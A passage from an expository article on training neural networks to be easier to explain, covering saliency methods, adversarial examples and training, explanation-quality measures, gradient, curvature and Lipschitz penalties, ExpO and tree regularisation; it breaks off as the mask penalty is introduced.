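# Training neural networks to be easier to explain: regularisation, feature constraints and the link with adversarial robustness

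## Explanations, adversarial examples and the idea of training for interpretability

Training for interpretability means changing how a neural network learns so that explanations of its predictions are clearer, more stable or more accurate. A neural network is a function with many parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The usual loss measures only these errors. Two networks can therefore reach the same accuracy by relying on different features of the input, and the loss doesn't favour the one whose features a person would accept as reasons for the prediction.

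Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells the case of a pneumonia risk model that learned that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below the average. Using the rule to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. The researchers noticed it because their model was a set of readable rules. Neural networks were more accurate on the same problem, but the researchers could not read what those networks had learned.

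Most explanation methods try to show what an already trained network relies on. Ross objects that these methods cannot correct the problems they reveal. He proposes training the network to predict well and explain well at the same time.

### Input gradients and saliency maps

Take a toy classifier for loan applications with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: income, existing debt and years at the current address. It computes the score

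$$S = 3 \cdot \text{income} - 2 \cdot \text{debt} + 0.5 \cdot \text{years} - 1$$

and approves the loan when S is above zero. An applicant with the values (0.6, 0.4, 0.8) gets 1.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, an approval. The input gradient, meaning the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, is (3, −2, 0.5). Raising income by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.3, raising debt by 0.1 would lower it by 0.2, and the address hardly counts.

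The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, not how much each feature contributed to it. The classifier is four times as sensitive to debt as to the address, but for this applicant debt lowered the score by 0.8 and the address raised it by 0.4, so the effect of debt was only twice as large.

A neural network's gradient changes from input to input, unlike that of a linear classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, handled this by treating an image classifier as approximately linear near a given image. The slopes of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass computes all of them. To produce the simplest form of saliency map, they took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels for each pixel and displayed the results as an image.

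Such maps are known to be noisy, with bright specks scattered over parts of the image that mean nothing to a viewer. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel while changing an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and found that the derivatives fluctuated sharply. They left open whether the specks show how a network makes its decisions.

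The other defect is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on x.

Four other methods come up often enough to need a short description. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy for saturation, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for images, usually a black one) to the input x:

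$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the flat example, x gets the full credit of 1. For the loan applicant, with a baseline of zeros, the scores equal the contributions 1.8, −0.8 and 0.4.

SmoothGrad makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, computes a saliency map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

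*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME greys out random patches of the image and records the model's prediction for each variant. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to these predictions, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily, and uses the weights as the explanation.

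*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose channels still contain rough information about position. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. This produces a coarse heat map, only 14 by 14 cells for some common networks.

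### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the perturbation that most increased a network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. The original and changed images can look identical to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, in which a classifier no longer recognises a panda after such a change.

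The loan classifier has adversarial examples too. An opponent who may change each feature by at most 0.1 needs only the signs of the gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each one. Lowering income to 0.5, raising debt to 0.5 and lowering the address value to 0.7 gives a score of −0.15, which turns the approval into a refusal.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general. When no feature may change by more than ε, the worst change to a linear model with weights w moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55. That sum grows with the number of inputs while each single change stays tiny. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the weights average 0.01 in size, a change of 1/255 per value, one step on the usual 8-bit scale, shifts the score by about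 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images of handwritten digits when ε was 0.25 and pixel values lay between 0 and 1.

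The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only with a norm, which measures the size of a change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget does best to make the largest changes where the gradient is largest. For the loan applicant, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is enough to overturn the decision, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 moves the score by only 0.364, which is narrowly too little to overturn the approval.

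Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation within the budget that most raises the loss on each training image. The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each one. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Since the exact maximum is out of reach for a deep network, the network trains against the worst perturbation the search finds, which may not be the worst within the budget.

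In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4.8 to 54.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent.

### One gradient, two uses

A saliency map is the derivative of a class score with respect to the input. The fast attack uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, simple algebra connects them:

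$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x S_k$$

where p_k is the probability the network assigns to class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The direction of attack is thus a weighted mixture of the gradients behind the saliency maps of all the classes. Simonyan and colleagues had described their map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, which is also a fair account of where an attacker should begin.

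Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) argued in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that when a method such as SmoothGrad removes specks from a saliency map, it may hide the network's real sensitivity to those pixels, which an attacker can still use. They suggested that the need for this cleaning may be a symptom of something wrong with the network. They therefore hypothesised that training a network to have smooth input gradients with fewer extreme values would make it both easier to interpret and harder to fool. Other researchers observed that networks trained only to resist attack also tend to have clearer saliency maps.

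Although robustness and interpretability both involve the gradient, a model can be easy to explain without being robust. The loan classifier is about as easy to explain as a model can be, yet a change of 0.1 per feature overturns its decision. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that a linear explanation describes a linear model with large coefficients almost perfectly, even though the model's output changes steeply with the input. Any link between robustness and interpretability in deep networks therefore has to be established by experiment, and the result may depend on which kind of interpretability is measured.

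### Measures of explanation quality

Fidelity applies to methods such as LIME, which explain a network f by means of a simpler model g. Plumb and colleagues sample points x′ from a neighbourhood N_x of the input and average the squared disagreement:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\right]$$

Lower is better, and for the loan classifier a linear g brings it to zero.

Input-side stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Plumb and colleagues measure this by averaging the squared distance between the explanation at x and the explanations at nearby points. For saliency maps, Bhusal and colleagues add noise weak enough to leave the prediction unchanged. They then compare the maps before and after using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image similarity.

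Output-side stability sets the change in the explanation against the change in the network's output. The measure Bhusal and colleagues use, relative output stability, is the largest value of

$$\frac{\left\|(\phi(x) - \phi(x'))/\phi(x)\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\; c\right)}$$

over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class. Here φ is the attribution, z the vector of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and c a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, lower values mean more stability. A high value means that the explanation moved a lot while the output hardly moved. A network can improve on the input side and get worse on the output side, so a bare claim that its explanations are "stable" leaves out something important.

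Sparsity is the concentration of an attribution on few features. The usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute attributions in ascending order, from φ₍₁₎ to φ₍d₎, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

Equal attributions give a Gini index of 0. A single non-zero attribution among d features gives 1 − 1/d, which is close to 1 for an image with thousands of pixels. The gradient (3, −2, 0.5) gives 0.30, out of a possible 0.67 for three features. A sparse map is easier to take in, but it may still be wrong.

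Localisation tests whether the attribution falls on the object in the picture. In the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies within a human-drawn box or outline of an object of the named class. A stricter version draws a box around the bright region and requires its overlap with the human-drawn box to exceed half the total area the two boxes cover. Both versions assume that the network's evidence lies on the object people labelled, as Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues explain in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022). But Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly picture in which the leaf also counted towards the prediction. If a network relies on the background, an accurate map of its evidence would score poorly in the pointing game.

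An explanation is faithful if the features it highlights are the ones the network uses. Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to test because nobody knows in advance which features those are. The common approach is to remove features and measure how the output changes. *RISE* (2018) proposed the current form of two such tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion blanks out pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class. A small area under the resulting curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Neither test needs human judges, which *RISE* counts as an advantage because a person can tell whether a map looks sensible but not whether it shows the true cause of a decision.

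Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to tests of this type in 2017. An image with holes in it is unlike the training images, so the score may drop for that reason alone. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy interpolated values to reduce the problem.

Nourelahi and colleagues found a further difficulty in comparing ordinary and robust networks. The ordinary networks they tested scored better on insertion and the robust ones on deletion, and both scores tracked the networks' general confidence. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for its robust counterpart. A probability curve that starts at 0.56 tends to enclose less area than one that starts at 0.89, regardless of the map's quality, so a better deletion score alone is very weak evidence that a robust network's maps are better.

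A computer can calculate all of these measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, place them at the least demanding of three levels of evaluation, which they call functionally grounded. It involves no human participants, and a formal quantity serves as a proxy for interpretability. Human-grounded evaluation uses people on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what would have to change to alter the output. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations help real users do their actual work better, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also accept proxies for methods that are still immature, and much of the literature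 relies on this exception.

### Before, during and after training

Explanation methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM are applied after training, so they work on existing networks and do not reduce their accuracy. If the explanations are poor, however, the user can only try another method. The opposite strategy is to build a model that is interpretable by construction, such as a short list of rules or a linear model with few weights. The model is then its own explanation, but the designer must choose from a restricted family of models, which may reduce accuracy.

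Adding a constraint during training lies between these. The network keeps its ordinary architecture, and the loss gains a second term, a regulariser R:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda R(\theta, x_i) \right]$$

The weight λ sets how much extra predictive loss training accepts for a better value of R. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Someone still has to apply an explanation method afterwards, but the hope is that the network will be easier to explain. Adversarial training also changes the loss, but its designers wanted security, and any gain in interpretability was a by-product.

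Plumb and colleagues distinguish regularisers that target an explanation's quality from those that target its content. Suppose the law forbids the lender to consider how long applicants have lived at their address. A content regulariser would penalise the third entry of the gradient, the 0.5, to push it towards zero. Designing one requires knowing which features are legitimate. A quality regulariser penalises, say, low fidelity or large differences between the explanations of neighbouring inputs. It doesn't require that knowledge because it leaves the choice of features to the data, but this means a model can rely on the wrong features and still have clear, stable explanations.

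Penalties on the content of explanations differ from general gradient penalties more in purpose than in mathematics. Ross's content penalty uses a mask that marks, for each training example, the inputs that ought not to matter, and it shrinks the gradient at those inputs. If the mask marks every input, the same formula shrinks the gradient everywhere, regardless of which inputs ought to matter.

Ross's case for constraining explanations depends on the explanation describing the model's behaviour faithfully. Otherwise, correcting the explanation may not correct the behaviour. The flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues shows how this could fail. Its gradient is already zero at x = 2, so a penalty on the gradient there would correct nothing, even though the output depends only on x.

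## Penalties that make a network smoother or easier to imitate

The oldest penalty used to improve explanations shrinks the input gradient. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation", a way to help networks generalise to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez revived it to test their hypothesis about smooth input gradients.

### Shrinking the input gradient

The penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the loss:

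$$\min_\theta \sum_{n} \left[ L(\theta, x_n, y_n) + \lambda \left\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y_n)\right\|_2^2 \right]$$

To reduce this penalty, the training algorithm needs the penalty's gradient with respect to the parameters θ. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to x, so this gradient involves second derivatives. The software computes this gradient by running a backward pass to the input and then backpropagating through that pass, hence the name.

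In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the gradient penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. Their adversarial training nearly tripled it, because each batch required evaluating the network, differentiating it and evaluating it again on the altered images. Networks trained with the gradient penalty also seemed to need more batches to converge, and some software can't compute the second derivatives it requires for some operations.

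The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas a saliency map shows the gradient of a class score, and one can shrink while the other grows. Suppose the loan classifier converts its score S into a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + e^(−S)). For the applicant with S = 0.4, whose correct label is "approve", p is 0.60 and the penalty is 2.13. Multiplying all the classifier's weights and its constant by ten raises the score to 4 and p to 0.98. The score is now ten times as sensitive to every feature, but the penalty falls to 0.43 because the classifier is more confident in the correct label.

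Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a variant that replaces the correct label with equal probabilities for all classes. For the loan classifier, the same tenfold scaling would raise this penalty from 0.13 to 308, so overconfidence no longer reduces the penalty. But the variant sometimes destabilised training, and the original gave slightly better accuracy under attack. Overconfidence doesn't seem to have been a problem in practice, since the penalised networks gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the other networks did.

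In their main experiments, Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradient penalty with ordinary training, adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a network a second time on its own output probabilities. They used small convolutional networks on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They built adversarial examples against each network and tested all the networks on them. Using an example built against one network on another is called a transfer attack, which someone can attempt without seeing inside the target network.

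The penalised networks resisted transfer attacks well on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in training, and the gradient penalty was generally better beyond that. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen λ by accuracy on transferred examples, which favoured the penalty in this comparison. The penalised networks did worse against white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against them.

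Setting λ too high ruins the network. The most heavily penalised networks were slow to reach high accuracy on ordinary images, and their accuracy was the same with and without an attack. A network that ignored its input would be useless, even though it would have a penalty of zero and be impossible to attack.

The evidence on interpretability was weaker than the evidence on robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the networks' input gradients side by side and judged those of the penalised networks smoother and more intuitive, but said they could make no quantitative claim. Their small pilot study with people concerned the adversarial examples, not the saliency maps. They also concluded that adversarial training makes networks more robust but not more interpretable, though they noted that a larger study would have to confirm this. They tested a weak form of adversarial training, which used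 a single step of the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 and gave equal weight to altered and unaltered images. Their conclusion is therefore little evidence about training against the stronger, many-step attack that later became standard.

### Explanations that change while predictions do not

A network's gradient can be small and still change direction abruptly from one input to the next. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, exploited such changes to attack the explanation instead of the prediction. They searched within an ℓ∞ budget for the perturbation that most changed an image's saliency map while leaving the predicted class the same. One version lowered the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third drew importance into a region the attacker had chosen. On ImageNet, perturbations that people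 could not see moved the highlighted area to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant. The attack worked on both plain and integrated gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Random noise can cause such changes without an attacker. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to images of digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME varied most.

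Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can freely choose the new explanation. In their opening example, the saliency map of an altered photograph spells out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. They altered 100 images for each of six explanation methods, minimising the distance between the image's map and a target map plus a term that penalised changes in the network's output. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically moved by about a thousandth.

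They explain geometrically why this is possible. All the inputs that give the same output as a particular image form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, even a short step along it turns the gradient a long way, while the output stays the same. Most image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which returns its input s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. In such a network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and the gradient jumps at every kink.

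Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta s}\right)$$

The larger β is, the sharper the bend and the closer it is to a ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction of the gradient changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the network's weights.

For a single neuron the argument takes only a few lines, which Bhusal and colleagues set out. Let f(x) = H(w·x), where w is the vector of weights and H the activation function, and write s = w·x. The gradient is H′(s)w. When the input moves from x to x′, and s to s′, the gradient therefore changes by

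$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)| \, \|w\|$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference in H′ equals H″ at some point between s and s′, multiplied by s′ − s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |s′ − s| is at most ‖w‖ times ‖x′ − x‖. Together these give

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max_s |H''(s)| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4. A softplus neuron with the loan classifier's weights (3, −2, 0.5) has ‖w‖² = 13.25, so its gradient is never longer than ‖w‖ = 3.64. We can compare the changes below, where the input moves by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, with this bound.

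| β | Bound on the change in the gradient | Largest change that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 33.1 | 3.64 |

Within the same small step, the explanation can hardly change when β = 1, but can go from almost nothing to its full length when β = 100, as it would with ReLU. The bound is accurate when the activation function bends gently, but at β = 100 it is nine times too large even for one neuron. It is therefore more useful for choosing what to reduce than for predicting how much a real network's explanations will change. The bound also applies to the absolute change, so halving the weights cuts it to a quarter, but because the gradient halves too, the bound relative to the gradient's length only halves.

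Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound for integrated gradients, with an extra term that depends on the slope of H and remains even when the curvature is zero. Perfect stability would be the wrong goal for this method because, even in a linear model, each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the scores have to change when the input changes.

### Reducing curvature during training

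Dombrowski and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and replaced ReLU with softplus, using a β of about 1, only when computing the explanation. This made maps much harder to manipulate and needed one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. But the explanation then describes a smoother function than the one that makes the predictions. Ross and Doshi-Velez's objection to SmoothGrad also applies, since the original network remains as sensitive as before.

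*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up by Dombrowski and some of the same colleagues, applies the remedy during training. It gives a bound on the network's second derivatives that grows with the size of the weights in every layer. Halving all the weights of a three-layer network cuts this bound by a factor of at least 16 and the corresponding bound on the gradient by a factor of 8. The paper therefore recommends weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training software includes.

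A more direct approach penalises the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives with respect to the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 23 billion entries. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes the exact penalty as very time-consuming and also tests a version that estimates the Hessian's size. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) instead makes softplus's β a learned parameter and penalises high values. Ordinary softplus returns a positive number when its input is 0, and these offsets accumulate over many layers, so the method uses a version that corrects for them.

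Plumb and colleagues tested weight decay on six tabular datasets and found almost no effect on the fidelity or stability of explanations from LIME and a similar method. On one dataset, LIME's explanations became less stable, with the average squared change rising from 0.022 to 0.032. These results do not contradict the curvature bound, which concerns the worst case, because they measure changes between randomly chosen nearby inputs. Still, weight decay is unlikely to make LIME explanations much more stable on ordinary data.

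### Networks with a bounded slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest rate at which its output can change. A 1-Lipschitz function satisfies |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for every pair of inputs, so its gradient is never longer than 1. A Lipschitz constraint, enforced by the design of each layer, guarantees short gradients everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty only encourages them at the training examples.

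The guarantee also certifies robustness. If a classifier decides by the sign of f, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change its decision. Dividing the loan classifier's score by 3.64 makes it 1-Lipschitz and reduces the applicant's score from 0.4 to 0.11, so no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.11 can overturn the approval.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combined this constraint with a special loss. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is

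$$\mathbb{E}_{y=-1}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y=1}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\right]$$

The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. The third penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it. Without the Lipschitz constraint, the network could lower the loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores. With the constraint, the problem is equivalent to one in optimal transport, which seeks the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Serrurier and colleagues prove that in the ideal solution, the gradient at an image lies along the line to the image the transport plan pairs it with in the other class. If the classes are separable, the nearest adversarial example also lies on that line.

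The saliency map therefore shows how to change the image into a member of the other class, which an ordinary network's map does not. On handwritten digits, following the gradient turns a 0 into a recognisable 5. The proof accounts for this better than the slope limit does. A 1-Lipschitz function can have kinks, as the absolute value function does at zero, so the limit alone does not stop explanations from changing abruptly.

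Serrurier and colleagues compared these networks with unconstrained ones of similar architecture on four image collections. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance of a group of pixels and the drop in the score after replacing those pixels with noise. For plain saliency maps on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. On pictures of cats and dogs, the difference was much smaller, 0.091 against 0.080. The constrained networks' maps were also more stable in every comparison. Grad-CAM did not benefit consistently, and on ImageNet its faithfulness was lower for the constrained network.

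These gains required three to six times as much training time, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75 to 67 per cent. Doubling the number of parameters raised it only to 70 per cent. The images produced by following the gradient were also less convincing on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that learning a transport plan for every pair of classes may be too difficult when there are 1,000 classes.

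### Making a network easy for a linear model to imitate

All the methods so far penalise some form of steepness or bending, but steepness alone does not make a function hard to explain. For x between 0 and 1, the squared slope of f(x) = 100x is 10,000 everywhere, while that of g(x) = 0.1 sin(50x) averages about 12.5, so a gradient penalty is much larger for f. Yet "the output rises by 100 for each unit of x" explains f completely, while no straight line describes g, because its slope swings between 5 and −5 over a distance of 0.06.

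Plumb and colleagues therefore penalise only the part of the network's behaviour that a linear explanation misses. Their method, ExpO (explanation-based optimisation), computes the penalty for each training example x as follows:

1. Sample m points from a neighbourhood of x.
2. Compute the network's predictions at these points.
3. Fit a linear model to the predictions by least squares.
4. Return the average squared difference between the linear model and the network.

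Every step in computing the penalty is differentiable, so ordinary training can reduce it along with the prediction error. The person training the network chooses the size of the neighbourhood. A gradient penalty does not allow this choice because a gradient describes the function only at a point, and a small ripple in the function can make the gradient misleading a short distance away.

For d features and m sampled points, the linear fit takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations. The method also needs more sampled points than the linear model has coefficients, because otherwise the linear model fits the points perfectly and the penalty is zero. For the 102 features of the widest table in the experiments, d³ is about a million. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is over three quadrillion, for each example at each step of training. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature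 at a time, and apart from running the network, its computation does not grow with d.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression problems, most of them from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. They measured the fidelity of LIME's explanations on data the networks had not seen:

| Dataset | LIME's error, ordinary training | LIME's error, ExpO | Prediction error, ordinary training | Prediction error, ExpO |
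|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Red wine | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Song release year | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.583 | 0.557 |

Explanations improved by between a quarter and more than nine-tenths on these four, and predictions were about as accurate as before or slightly better. Explanations from MAPLE also improved, even though MAPLE learns its neighbourhoods from the data and so does not use the ones ExpO trained on. On a task of predicting deaths in hospital, LIME's error fell from 0.182 to 0.051 for one of the two class scores, and accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent without ExpO. People in a user study also found the explanations more useful. The version of ExpO that needs less computation helped less on average, and it lowered accuracy on the hospital data to 82.0 per cent.

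For images, where the effect of brightening one pixel means little, Plumb and colleagues use a different penalty. This stability penalty is the average squared difference between the network's output at x and at nearby points. For small random changes, it is approximately a constant times the squared length of the output's gradient, so it acts as a gradient penalty without requiring second derivatives. On handwritten digits, it reduced the average squared distance between neighbouring saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008, with accuracy unchanged at 99 per cent. This reduction overstates the improvement if the gradients also became shorter, because making every gradient 93 times shorter would lower the measure by the same amount without changing how any map looks. The published maps do look better, with more concentration on the pen strokes, but the measure cannot show how much of the reduction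 came from shorter gradients.

ExpO is also limited by its choice of imitator, because how easy a network is to imitate depends on the kind of model imitating it. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains small decision trees poorly. A tree's output is constant over a region and then jumps, and a straight line fits a jump badly. Yet a person can easily follow a small tree.

### Making a network easy for a decision tree to imitate

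In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained networks to be easy to imitate with a decision tree, so that doctors could work through a prediction by hand, one yes-or-no test at a time. Their method, tree regularisation, fits a decision tree to the network's predictions and penalises the average number of tests the tree applies to an example. They chose this average path length over the tree's total size because a large tree can still be quick to use if most examples need only a few tests.

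A tree changes in jumps when the network's parameters change, so the path length has no useful derivative. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network, the surrogate, to predict the path length from all the main network's parameters. The surrogate is differentiable, so its prediction can serve as the penalty when training the main network. The surrogate learns from pairs of parameter settings and true path lengths collected during training. Early on there are too few pairs, so Wu and colleagues add random parameter settings and settings from separate unpenalised runs. Later they discard old pairs, whose settings no longer resemble the current network's. On speech recordings, an epoch that included retraining the surrogate took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 for weight decay. Retraining the surrogate only once every 25 epochs reduced the average to 2,191 seconds.

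The clinical tests used recurrent networks, which read a patient's record one time step at a time. One dataset held hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and another held records of 53,236 patients with HIV. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On the sepsis data, at path lengths of 2 to 10, networks trained with tree regularisation had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with the alternatives.

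A specialist reviewed two of the sepsis trees. The tree for mechanical ventilation tested respiration rate, carbon dioxide and two measures of oxygen, which he considered sensible because they all reflect how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital unexpectedly gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. For HIV, a tree predicting which patients would fail to take their drugs regularly used viral load and the number of earlier treatments, which clinicians confirmed are useful predictors.

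However, the tree only approximates the network. Across twelve prediction tasks, the two agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of test examples. Agreement was lowest for death in hospital, the task with the puzzling tree, so an odd branch there may reflect an error in the imitation rather than anything the network learned.

A strong penalty also costs accuracy. These are Wu and colleagues' results for predicting mechanical ventilation, with path lengths added up over the five outcomes the network predicts:

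| Model | Total path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 94.2 | 0.878 |
| Network, λ = 70 | 61.0 | 0.881 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.834 |
| Network, λ = 5,000 | 26.1 | 0.675 |
| Network, λ = 8,000 | 13.4 | 0.503 |
| Decision tree alone | 76.2 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 32.5 | 0.824 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without hurting performance. The specialist's trees came from training with λ = 2,000, which still left about ten tests per outcome. With larger penalties the network performed worse than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and at λ = 8,000 it did no better than chance. For this outcome, anyone who needs very short paths would do better with the linear classifier.

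Sometimes no small tree can imitate the network well over all its inputs. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore uses a separate small tree for each of several regions of the input space, which people define in advance. Both the regions and the individual inputs have to make sense to the user. A doctor can judge a tree's test on respiration rate, but a test on the brightness of one pixel means little to anyone, and the paper leaves images to future work.

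## Penalties that tell a network which inputs to use

A network can satisfy ExpO or tree regularisation and still diagnose skin cancer from the ruler next to a mole. The ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. A network that relies on a shortcut fails when the pattern changes. Penalties on the content of explanations can steer training away from shortcuts that someone has already noticed.

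### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the mask penalty. With A_nd equal to 1 if the mask covers input d of training example n, and 0 otherwise, the loss is

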